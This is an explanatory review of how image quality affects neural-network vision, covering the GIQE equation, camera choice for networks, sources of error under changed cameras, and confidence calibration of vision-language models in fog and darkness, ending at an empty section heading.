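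The General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) predicts the rating from a camera's properties, before anyone has taken a picture. Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, give version 5:

NIIRS = A₀ + A₁ log₁₀ GSD + A₂[1 − exp(A₃/SNR)] log₁₀ RER + A₄(log₁₀ RER)⁴ + A₅/SNR

GSD, the ground sample distance, is the width of ground that one pixel covers. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. RER, the relative edge response, measures sharpness as the share of the brightness change at an edge that occurs within one pixel. When GSD is measured in inches, the constants A₀ to A₅ are 9.57, −3.32, 3.32, −1.9, −2 and −1.8.

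Bergstrom, Conran and Messinger (2023), in *Gaussian Blur and Relative Edge Response*, derive RER for a bell-shaped blur. If σ is the standard deviation of the blur in pixels, RER is approximately erf(1/(2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. A blur of one pixel gives an RER of about 0.38. Two blurs combine as √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so one pixel of blur from the lens and one from processing combine to about 1.4 pixels and reduce RER to about 0.28.

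With these constants, the equation gives the following changes in the predicted rating:

| Change to the picture | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Each pixel covers half the width of ground | +1.0 |
| SNR falls from 50 to 5, with perfectly sharp edges | −0.3 |
| One-pixel blur added at an SNR of 50 | −0.1 |
| One-pixel blur added at an SNR of 5 | −0.5 |

Blur only slightly lowers estimated image quality in a clean picture, because version 5 allows for analysts who sharpen pictures themselves. In a noisy picture, sharpening also amplifies the noise, so the same blur lowers estimated quality about five times as much. A camera designer who looked at blur and noise separately would miss this effect.

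### Which camera suits a neural network?

Jaffe and colleagues tested whether the camera that the GIQE rates highest is also the best for a neural network. They used 35,000 satellite pictures from the Functional Map of the World collection, with 1,000 in each of 35 classes such as swimming pools, solar farms and road bridges. A simulator degraded each picture to what a less capable camera would have taken from an altitude of 500 km. It added lens blur, made the pixels coarser, and added photon and read noise.

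For each simulated camera, the researchers trained a network on 90% of the pictures and tested it on the other 10%, rotating the groups so that each picture was tested once. Training and test pictures therefore always had the same quality, and the results were not affected by a difference in quality between them.

The main variable was the focal length, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 metre. Increasing it over this range reduces the width of ground each pixel covers from 30 metres to 3 metres. But with the same lens opening, each pixel also receives less light, so the picture becomes noisier. The best focal length is a compromise between resolution and noise.

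The researchers tested four networks already trained on everyday photographs. On the original satellite pictures, accuracy ranged from 47.6% for SqueezeNet, the smallest network, to 62.3% for DenseNet-161. Despite this gap, similar cameras worked best for all four. Retrieval precision, which measures how well a network ranks pictures of the same class as most alike, was highest at a focal length of 0.6 metres for SqueezeNet and 0.5 metres for the other three.

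The objects made a larger difference. The best focal length was 0.3 metres for swimming pools and 0.8 metres for solar farms. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that a pool's bright blue remains visible with coarse pixels, whereas a solar farm is recognisable by its grid, which needs finer pixels. A camera that is best on average may therefore be a poor choice for a system that looks for only one kind of object. The average result became stable with about 15 or more classes. A network trained on 20 classes had the same best focal length when tested on 15 classes it had never seen.

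The networks were compared with the GIQE using the optical quality factor Q = λF/p, where λ is the wavelength, F is the focal length divided by the lens diameter and p is the pixel spacing. Q measures the width of the lens's blur relative to the width of a pixel. Across several lens openings, the best Q averaged 0.48 for DenseNet-161 after further training on the satellite pictures, and 0.84 for the GIQE. For a given lens opening, Q is proportional to focal length, so someone who followed the GIQE would choose a focal length about 1.75 times as long as the network's best.

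Without the further training, the same network did best at a Q of 0.83, almost exactly where the GIQE peaked. But its retrieval precision was only about 0.05, compared with 0.21 to 0.26 after training. The best camera for a network therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on its design. An engineer who tests candidate cameras with an untrained or unsuitable model could pick the wrong one.

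The comparison has two weaknesses, which Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge. The GIQE applies to cameras with a Q between 1 and 2, but most of the simulated cameras had a Q below 1, where false stripes from aliasing become more common. The study also compared the networks only with the equation, and no people rated the simulated pictures. Human analysts might therefore have preferred cameras closer to those that worked best for the networks than the GIQE predicts. The results are stronger evidence that the GIQE shouldn't be used to design such cameras than that people and networks differ.

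### Why one equation can fit both people and networks

*Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision* (Bergstrom, 2023) found that the form of the GIQE, meaning its arrangement of terms for resolution, sharpness and noise, can predict how a network's performance falls as pictures get worse. This need not conflict with the result of Jaffe and colleagues, because the equation's constants can still differ between people and networks, and those constants determine which camera is best.

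A simplified example shows how. Suppose that an observer's score rises by a points whenever the focal length f doubles and falls by c/SNR because of noise. If photon noise dominates and the lens opening stays the same, doubling f cuts the light in each pixel to a quarter and halves the signal-to-noise ratio. SNR is then s/f for some constant s, and the score, apart from a fixed amount, is

a log₂ f − c f/s

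Performance is highest at a focal length of f = a s/(c ln 2). An observer who gains half as much from finer pixels, or loses twice as much to noise, does best with half the focal length. A person and a network could therefore follow the same equation but do best with different focal lengths.

Bergstrom's other results support this explanation. Performance fell fairly smoothly as blur and noise increased, but was relatively insensitive to resolution under a range of conditions. In the example, low sensitivity to resolution corresponds to a small *a* and so to a shorter focal length, which is what Jaffe and colleagues found. The explanation is still an inference from two separate studies, and a direct test would fit the constants for people and for a network on the same pictures.

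A good fit is also weak evidence about how networks work. Bergstrom found that other image-quality models, which lack the GIQE's long history, generally fitted network performance as well or better. An older version of the GIQE modelled the effect of blur better in some cases. The GIQE's advantage is practical, because engineers already calculate its three inputs when they design a camera.

Much of this work concerns classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture. Bergstrom and Messinger (2024), in *Image quality and object detection performance*, extended it to object detectors, which must also find where each object is. They varied resolution, blur and noise, and compared detectors trained only on high-quality pictures with detectors trained further on degraded ones. In their experiments, detectors and classifiers responded to poor pictures in very similar ways, and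 both could still perform well on poor pictures if they had trained on similar ones.

Networks show a gap like the one between Johnson's recognition and identification tasks. *How Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks in Fine-Grained Image* cites evidence that low image quality does more harm when the classes are very similar. Telling such classes apart depends more on texture and other fine detail, and blur and noise remove that detail first.

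### People and a network looking through a thermal camera

Zhang and colleagues compared how well people and a network did on a task in which contrast was often the main problem. They drove around Florida with a thermal camera and a near-infrared camera and photographed distant towers, many partly hidden by trees or buildings. Eleven people then looked for the towers in 150 pictures, which contained 145 towers. The researchers reduced the near-infrared pictures to about the thermal camera's resolution of 640 × 512 pixels.

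The TTP curve fitted the results well, with an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.94 for the thermal pictures and 0.91 for the near-infrared ones. V50 was 6.7 cycles for the thermal pictures and 5.5 for the near-infrared ones. According to the fitted model, people would find half of the towers at 1.37 km with the thermal camera and at 3.38 km with the near-infrared camera. The thermal range was shorter mainly because the air was humid. The researchers estimated that only 23% of the thermal contrast and 75% of the near-infrared contrast remained after each kilometre, which leaves about 5% and 56% after two kilometres.

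They had previously trained YOLOv4, an object detector, on 264 thermal pictures and found that it outperformed people beyond about 1,100 metres on unobstructed towers. A plausible reason is that a network works directly on the pixel values, so it may be able to use differences too faint for a person to see, as long as they exceed the noise. A person sees faint contrast only if the display and the eye can convey it, and the TTP formula includes the eye's threshold.

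But the comparison is weak. For people, it used the fitted chance of finding a tower, whereas for the network it used the average confidence score, counting missed towers as zero. A confidence of 0.8 does not mean the network finds 80% of towers. The network's average also covered only towers against a clear sky, while many of the towers in the human test had clutter around them. The network missed 49 of the 157 towers (31%) in its road test, and most of those had trees or power cables in front of or behind them. The study shows that the human model fits people well on this task, but does not establish how much farther away a network can detect towers.

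A fairer test would give people and the network the same pictures and compare their hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. Since trials with people are slow and expensive, engineers also use simpler tests, such as asking which of four ways a triangle points. Wegner and Keßler (2024), in *Comparison for thermal imager performance assessment*, called it an open question whether the triangle test ranks thermal cameras in the same order as an object detector would. To investigate, they applied the same simulated blur and noise to the images for both tasks.

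### Do newer detectors need less from the camera?

The networks in these comparisons are several years old. Newer ones are more accurate on good pictures but not necessarily less sensitive to bad ones. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) tested detectors on underwater pictures, where poor visibility is common. YOLOv12, a much later model in the same family as YOLOv4, performed best overall but was highly vulnerable to noise. The study attributes the loss of accuracy to damaged edges and textures, the same fine detail that Johnson's bar patterns measure.

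The number of training pictures and labelled examples affected detection more than the objects' appearance did. An object's size in pixels is therefore a poor guide to a detector's accuracy if the object's class is rare in the training data. Neither Johnson's rule nor version 5 of the GIQE has a term for compression, although *Robustness of YOLO models for object detection in remote sensing images* (Touati Adli et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which compression made neural-network detectors less accurate.

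No single N50 therefore applies to all neural networks. Jaffe and colleagues recommend measuring the intended model on the intended kind of data, and retraining it at each camera setting. Their simulator can only make pictures worse, so the original pictures must be at least as good as those from the best camera under consideration. Retraining can change the result considerably. In the underwater study, adding noisy pictures to the training data made the detectors more robust, so at least part of YOLOv12's weakness came from a mismatch between training and test pictures.

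## What happens when the camera or the surroundings differ from the training data?

Lost information and a mismatch with the training data can both raise a model's error. Working out how much of the error comes from each helps an engineer choose a remedy that will work.

### Three parts of the error

Let A be the conditions under which a model trained and B the conditions under which it now works. E(A→B) is its error rate under B. E(B→B) is the error rate of the same kind of model after training on the same number of pictures from B. If L_B is the Bayes error under B, then

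E(A→B) = L_B + [E(B→B) − L_B] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

This is always true because L_B and E(B→B) each appear on the right once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

| Part | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| L_B | The sensor limit under the new conditions | A better sensor, more light or a shorter distance |
| E(B→B) − L_B | The model's own shortfall, which remains even if it trains under B | A better design or more training data |
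| E(A→B) − E(B→B) | The mismatch loss from training under A | Training under B, or making B's data look like A's |

Retraining the model on pictures from B measures the mismatch loss. This loss can be negative, for instance if a network learns the shape of a car better from well-lit pictures than from dark ones.

Retraining alone cannot show how much of a model's error comes from the sensor and how much from the model itself. However, the error that the sensor makes unavoidable can be no higher than the best available model's error.

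### Equal losses with opposite remedies

In the earlier example, a reading averages 0 for an 8 and 2 for a B, with noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose a model has learned the best threshold, 1, so its error equals the Bayes error of 15.9%. The operator then installs a camera that adds 1 to every reading. The averages move to 1 and 3, but the model still answers "B" for anything above 1. It now misreads half of the 8s and 2.3% of the Bs, so its error is

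[Φ(0) + Φ(−2)] / 2 = (50% + 2.3%) / 2 ≈ 26.1%

Both bell curves have shifted by the same amount and overlap as much as before, so the sensor limit is still 15.9%. The other 10 percentage points of error are mismatch loss, and changing the threshold to 2 removes them.

If the noise doubles instead, the averages stay at 0 and 2 and the best threshold is still 1. The error rises to 30.9%, as in the earlier noise calculation. All of this error is due to the sensor limit, and retraining would produce the same threshold.

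Accuracy alone does not reveal which problem has occurred. A rise in noise from 1 to 1.56 produces the same error as the offset, but the remedies have opposite effects:

| Change | Error before any repair | Error after retraining | Error after halving the noise, with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera adds 1 to every reading | 26.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| Noise rises from 1 to 1.56 | 26.1% | 26.1% | 10.0% |

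An operator who bought a quieter sensor to fix the offset would gain about one point, because half of the 8s would still fall above the threshold. In this case, the share of "B" answers can help the operator distinguish an offset from extra noise, but only if the operator knows that the two characters are equally common. The model answers "B" 74% of the time with the offset and half the time with extra noise.

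Poor data can also hide a mismatch. If the camera adds 1 to every reading and doubles the noise, the error is 32.9%, and the sensor limit accounts for 30.9%. The offset therefore adds only 2 percentage points to the error, whereas it added 10 with the quieter camera.

### Moving a network between cameras

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, measured how changing cameras affects a network that finds cars. They trained the network from scratch on 3,000 pictures from one of three collections of street scenes, then tested it on all three. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. Repeating the training changed the scores by less than about 0.01.

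| Test pictures | Trained on KITTI | Trained on Berkeley Deep Drive | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Cityscapes | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The mismatch loss is the gap between a score and the one in the same row for training on the matching collection. It depends strongly on which collection is used for training and which for testing. The loss is 0.27 when a model trained on Cityscapes is tested on the Berkeley pictures, but less than 0.04 in the reverse case. The researchers suggest that this is because the Berkeley pictures come from many cameras and the Cityscapes pictures from one type.

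The collections differ in more than their cameras, however. KITTI's labels, for example, leave out cars less than 25 pixels high, so a detector trained on them tends to miss small cars that the other collections count.

Liu and colleagues simulated 4,000 city scenes and calculated what different sensors would record, so that they could change one property of the sensor while keeping the scenes the same. Each part of the error dominated in at least one of their tests.

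Bit depth affected the score only when it differed between training and use. A network trained on 8-bit monochrome data scored 0.79 on 8-bit data, and one trained on 10-bit data scored the same on 10-bit data. When the data were swapped, the 8-bit network scored 0.62 and the 10-bit network scored 0.72.

For exposure, poor data was a bigger problem than a mismatch with the training data. One simulated camera set its exposure by the brightest part of the scene, so a bright sky could leave the cars too dark. Even after training on this camera's pictures, the network scored only 0.71 on them, compared with 0.79 for a camera that set its exposure by the centre of the frame. Networks trained on the better exposures scored 0.69 and 0.71 on the dark pictures, so the mismatch caused almost no loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor data. That is plausible, but the study retrained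 only one kind of network, so it can't rule out a shortfall in the network itself.

One such shortfall occurred with raw 8-bit colour data. A network trained on these data scored only 0.375, but the score rose to 0.80 after demosaicing. Demosaicing adds no information, so the raw data must already have contained enough for a score of 0.80, and the network's own shortfall was at least 0.42. A network trained on 10-bit raw data scored 0.21 on the 8-bit data, a further mismatch loss of 0.16.

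Moving networks between monochrome and colour sensors did no harm as long as the data had 10 bits, with scores of about 0.79 in every combination. Changing the curve that adjusts brightness lowered scores sharply, but networks trained with the new curve did about as well as before.

Changes in the surroundings often affect several parts of the error at once. In tests on the Berkeley pictures, networks trained on daytime pictures did poorly on nighttime ones, and vice versa. Even networks trained on nighttime pictures did worse at night than daytime networks did during the day, so retraining would recover only some of the loss.

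### Real captures under different light and settings

Baek and colleagues used a real camera to create a test collection called ImageNet-ES. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen and photographed each one many times. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's ISO setting, shutter speed and aperture. This gave 202,000 pictures in 200 classes. The test set covers 1,000 of the photographs, each captured with 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures under both lighting conditions.

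ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 86.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% across the manual settings and to 32.2% with automatic exposure. Automatic exposure is designed to make pictures that look good to people, and Baek and colleagues found that people could read some of the pictures with the lowest recognition accuracy more easily than some of those with the highest. At least some of the failures were therefore on pictures that still contained the necessary information.

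DINOv2-g, a much larger model trained on more varied data, was 79.6% accurate across the manual settings, so sensor limits can explain an error rate of at most about 20% there. ResNet-50's error rate was 49.8%, so at least 29 points must have come from mismatch with its training data or the model's own weaknesses. By the same reasoning, those two causes account for at least 52 of ResNet-50's 68 points of error with automatic exposure.

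Retraining recovered a small part of the loss. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on original photographs, and it scored 49.6% on the test captures. When they repeated the training with real captures replacing half of the photographs, accuracy rose to 55.8%, still 30 points below accuracy on the originals. The gain of about 6 points probably underestimates the loss caused by the mismatch between training and test data, because the captures showed only 1,000 different photographs and the training and test settings differed. Retraining could not recover all of the remaining loss, because the most extreme settings destroyed essential features of the pictures.

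The effect of the surroundings also depended on the camera's settings. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by as much as 18.2 points with some manual settings. A test that varies only the light or only the camera can miss such combinations.

A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it differently from a solid object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced *ImageNet-ES Diverse*, a set of 192,000 captures of objects that do not emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these objects as printed pictures under six lighting conditions. Yuan and colleagues recaptured some of the pictures and found that accuracy still depends strongly on print size and zoom, so the differences between models in such tests are more informative than the absolute figures.

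One possible reason for these losses is that training collections cover a narrow range of camera settings. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) examined COCO, a standard collection for training object detectors. Camera settings were available for just under 60% of its pictures, and nearly 90% of those had short exposures and an ISO of 800 or less. Four detectors trained on COCO achieved their usual accuracy on such pictures, but their scores fluctuated widely at other settings. Tsotsos and colleagues caution that they had few test pictures at the unusual settings, and that these may have shown different objects.

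### One object, several webcams

Changing the camera can change a network's answers even if the settings stay the same. Brown and colleagues photographed five drinking vessels with six webcams, at five distances and against three backgrounds. They used every resolution each webcam offered and swapped the webcams in random order so that drift in the lighting would not favour any one webcam. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k then classified the 4,650 pictures.

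Three of the webcams had similar angles of view, so 150 matching pictures could be compared for each background. The table gives the range for the three pairs of these webcams.

| Background | Share of pictures with the same answer | Agreement corrected for chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81–86% | 0.49–0.56 |
| A few other objects | 43–59% | 0.35–0.50 |
| Cluttered | 37–51% | 0.25–0.43 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because the network called almost everything a cup or a mug when the background was plain, so its answers would often have matched by chance. Clutter reduced both observed agreement and kappa, but it reduced kappa less.

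For one vessel against the cluttered background, the network labeled 58% of one webcam's pictures "cup" and none "coffee mug". With another webcam, it labeled 2% "cup" and 40% "coffee mug". Such reversals tended to occur when the network gave the two classes similar probabilities. Similarly, in the offset example, adding a constant changes the answer only for readings near the threshold.

Brown and colleagues left open which vessels were cups and which were mugs, so they measured disagreement rather than error. They did not retrain the network, so their results cannot separate the effect of mismatch with the training data from the effect of lost information. The 150 pictures show only 25 arrangements of vessel and distance, each at six resolutions, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 150 different arrangements.

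### Traces of the camera in image encoders

Many newer systems use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content should have similar embeddings, so developers can reuse one encoder for many tasks. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, including versions of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. They found that embeddings also contain information about the camera and its processing.

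The first experiment tested whether a picture's embedding alone was enough to predict how software had processed the picture. With the best caption-trained encoders, a simple classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression (out of six), sharpening (out of three) or resizing (out of three) more than 80% of the time.

Predicting the camera was harder to test, because some cameras may be more popular for certain subjects. A classifier might recognize birds, for example, instead of the camera that bird photographers prefer. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder and more than 30% with some.

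These traces can change what a system recognizes. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by finding the labelled pictures with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all the labelled pictures had a different compression level from the test picture than when they all shared its level. But in the most sensitive encoders, accuracy changed considerably when compression level was correlated with class. Pictures of the wrong class could look like better matches because they shared the test picture's compression level.

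The researchers then photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find its match among many others. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. In one case, the success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. The matching photographs were the same in both versions of the test, so information lost in the camera cannot explain the difference.

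If a factory photographs faulty parts with a phone and good parts with an older camera, a system that compares embeddings might judge a good part faulty because it was photographed with the phone. Testing with pictures from both cameras would not reveal the problem if the faulty parts in the test were also all photographed with the phone and the good parts with the older camera.

Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive, and self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, were the least. Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is because self-supervised encoders are trained on heavily altered copies of each picture, with changed colours and cropping. In a further experiment, training a caption-trained model with such alterations reduced the traces. They still could not establish the cause in existing encoders, partly because many developers keep their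 training data private.

### Does artificial damage prepare a model for real changes?

Altering the training pictures can help, but two older studies found that the benefit may not extend to kinds of change missing from those pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network similar to ResNet-50 on pictures from 16 everyday categories. With uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, in both the training and test pictures, the network did better than people. But when the training pictures had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, it did no better than chance on pictures with uniform noise.

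The two kinds of noise look much the same to people. After training on uniform noise, the network could outperform people on it, so the information was available and the network could use it. Most of the failure was therefore mismatch loss.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, made a much broader comparison, of 204 models under 213 test conditions. They wanted to know whether models that resist artificial damage also cope better with new, unaltered photographs. A model that is more accurate on the standard test usually does better on other tests too, so they removed this effect by calculating

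ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed pictures, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed pictures that is typical of ordinary models with the same acc₁. For example, if ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test reach 70% on the new pictures, a model that scores 80% and 75% has a ρ of 5 points.

One of the tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure for the original ImageNet test. The correlation between ρ for artificial damage and ρ for ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. People do about equally well on the old and new photographs, so missing information does not explain the models' lower accuracy on the new ones.

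ImageNetV2 does not isolate changes of camera, but the experiments with ImageNet-ES do. Baek and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with several kinds of altered pictures:

| Pictures used for further training | Accuracy on artificially damaged pictures | Accuracy on real captures |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with mild digital alterations | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Originals with mild and strong digital alterations | 57.4% | 49.1% |
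| Half originals, half real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Training with strong digital alterations helped with artificial damage but not with real captures. Training on real captures helped mainly with other real captures. Another ResNet-50 in the same study, trained with strong alterations, reached 61.4% across the manual settings, 11 points more than the standard version. But Baek and colleagues list a larger original training set for it, so the alterations may not have caused the gain.

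### What larger and more varied training sets have changed

Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that only more varied training data helped with several kinds of natural change, and that its benefits were small. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 million pictures showed no benefit. Training on a random fraction of ImageNet reduced accuracy but did not change ρ. Adding variety therefore seemed to matter more than adding pictures of the same kind.

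Later models lose much less. The table shows results from ImageNet-ES for the original photographs and for captures at all the manual settings.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on captures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 86.3% | 50.2% | 36.1 points |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-1k | 92.0% | 65.6% | 26.4 points |
| OpenCLIP-b | 2 billion with captions | 94.3% | 71.0% | 23.3 points |
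| DINOv2-b | 142 million selected pictures | 93.6% | 73.9% | 19.7 points |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million selected pictures | 94.7% | 79.6% | 15.1 points |

OpenCLIP-b and DINOv2-b did better on the captures than SwinV2-B, which had less training data. The three models are almost the same size, so size does not explain the difference. The amount of data may not fully explain it either, because their training methods also differ. DINOv2-b did better than OpenCLIP-b with far fewer training pictures, which suggests that the selection of pictures or the training method can matter more than the number of pictures.

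*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets. With moderate artificial damage, their failure rates ranged from 13.2% to 25.8%. All four training sets were large, but the study attributes the best result to combining high-quality data from several sources.

*DINOv3* (2025) was 13 points more accurate than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs of objects. It was also 10 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. On artificially damaged pictures, it had the best results of the models compared. None of these tests varies a real camera's settings, so they don't show how much of the 15-point loss on ImageNet-ES a newer model would recover.

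More training data does not necessarily remove a model's dependence on the camera. Caption-trained encoders learn from some of the largest image collections, yet they were the most sensitive to camera traces in tests by Ramos and colleagues.

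## Does a model's confidence fall when its input gets worse?

A model's confidence often hardly falls when its input gets worse, and can even rise. One target-recognition model that the US Air Force tested was about 90% confident while it was usually wrong. A model that loses accuracy in fog or darkness is much safer if its confidence falls too, because an operator can then set the doubtful answers aside.

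### Measuring calibration

A model has good calibration if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an engineer sorts labelled answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In the form that Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses,

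ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a number-plate reader gives these results on 1,000 characters:

| Answers in the group | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
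| 100 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 points |

The ECE is 6.5 percentage points. The reader is too confident in the first two groups and not confident enough in the last, and both errors add to the ECE.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help to find its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

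One kind of confidence can have a better ECE but a worse AUROC than another. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested a small vision-language model, a program that answers written questions about pictures. The model's written confidence, the number it gives when asked how sure it is, had an ECE of 1.1 points and an AUROC of 56%. Its internal confidence, the probability it calculates for the words of its answer, had an ECE of 5.3 points and an AUROC of 95% for the same answers.

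### Why confidence can rise as the data get worse

In the example of the 8 and the B, readings average 0 for an 8 and 2 for a B, with noise of standard deviation s. The logarithm of the odds that a reading x comes from a B is the difference between the logarithms of the two bell curves:

log-odds = [x² − (x − 2)²] / (2s²) = 2(x − 1) / s²

The probability of a B is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). A model trained on data with s = 1 has in effect learned the formula 2(x − 1) for the log-odds. If the noise doubles, the correct formula becomes (x − 1)/2, so the model's log-odds are four times the correct value. For a reading of 2, its confidence is 88% when it should be 62%.

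The table compares accuracy with average confidence for this model under several changes.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 84% | 84% |
| Noise doubles | 69% | 88% |
| Camera adds 1 to every reading | 74% | 86% |
| All contrast disappears (both characters average 1) | 50% | 78% |

When the noise doubles, accuracy drops by 15 points and average confidence rises by 4. Confidence rises because the extra noise pushes readings further from 1 in both directions, and the model's formula assigns higher confidence to readings further from 1. In the last row, the readings contain no information about the character, yet the model is still 78% confident on average. Calibration therefore depends on conditions, and a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not be well calibrated outdoors.

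### Vision-language models in fog and darkness

Real models show the same pattern. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs. Fog with visibility V lets through a share e^(−3.912 z/V) of the light from an object at distance z and replaces the rest with grey, so an object at distance V keeps 2% of its contrast. The researchers drew a red box around one object in each picture and asked five small models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, to name it from four options. To save time, they tested two models on only the first 600 or 400 pictures.

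These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last column shows how often the model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" when the researchers added that option.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Written confidence | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
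| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |

The typical scene was about 14 metres away. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, contrast at that distance is far too small for an 8-bit picture to record, and accuracy was no better than on a blank grey rectangle. Retraining couldn't restore accuracy because the pictures no longer contained the information, but a well-calibrated model's confidence would have been about 25%. Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence was 82% even for the blank rectangle.

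Three of the other models were similar, with internal confidence of 68% to 84% in the densest fog. SmolVLM2 was the exception, as its internal confidence fell from 70% to 38% while its accuracy fell from 85% to 25%. It was underconfident on clear pictures. The written confidence of the largest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, also fell, from 95% to 61%. Instructing Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was unclear didn't help. Its average written confidence in the densest fog was 96% with that instruction and 90% without it.

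The distances in metres are approximate because a program estimated the depth of each scene, but the ratio between the visibility at which accuracy falls and the visibility at which confidence falls does not depend on that scale. For the four confident models, internal confidence would have fallen only at one-sixth or less of the visibility at which accuracy fell, if it fell at all.

Severe darkness can sharply reduce a model's accuracy while barely lowering its confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, altered 100 food photographs in six ways at three strengths. At the strongest settings for compression, blur, glare, tilt and resampling, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy stayed at 87% or more, and its internal confidence was a good guide to its mistakes, with an AUROC of 91% to 98%. In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but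 written confidence fell by only 3 points and internal confidence by 6. The AUROC of internal confidence dropped to 62%, which is not clearly better than chance with so few pictures.

The exact accuracy is uncertain. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous reports 60% for the same model on food photographs darkened by the same factor. Differences in prompting and scoring may explain some of the gap.

Compressing a model to fit a small computer can also make its confidence less reliable. Storing Qwen2-VL-2B's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 95% to 80%. A 7-billion-parameter version, also stored in 4 bits, reached 98%. But larger models don't always have reliable confidence. Erol found that a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 99.9% confident in every one of its 2,000 answers to questions about undamaged photographs,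 although it was right 55.6% of the time. Erol's blur test used only 100 pictures and a mild blur, and both models still answered 97 correctly, so it is weak evidence about calibration on poor pictures.

How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy will drop. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered pictures in 133 ways and averaged the results of nine models. On MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling or warping the picture. Turning pictures upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points even though it removes no information, so that loss must come from a mismatch with the training data or from the models' own weaknesses.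 The main comparison measured accuracy but not confidence, so it can't show whether the models became less confident as they made more mistakes.

### Right answers that do not come from the picture

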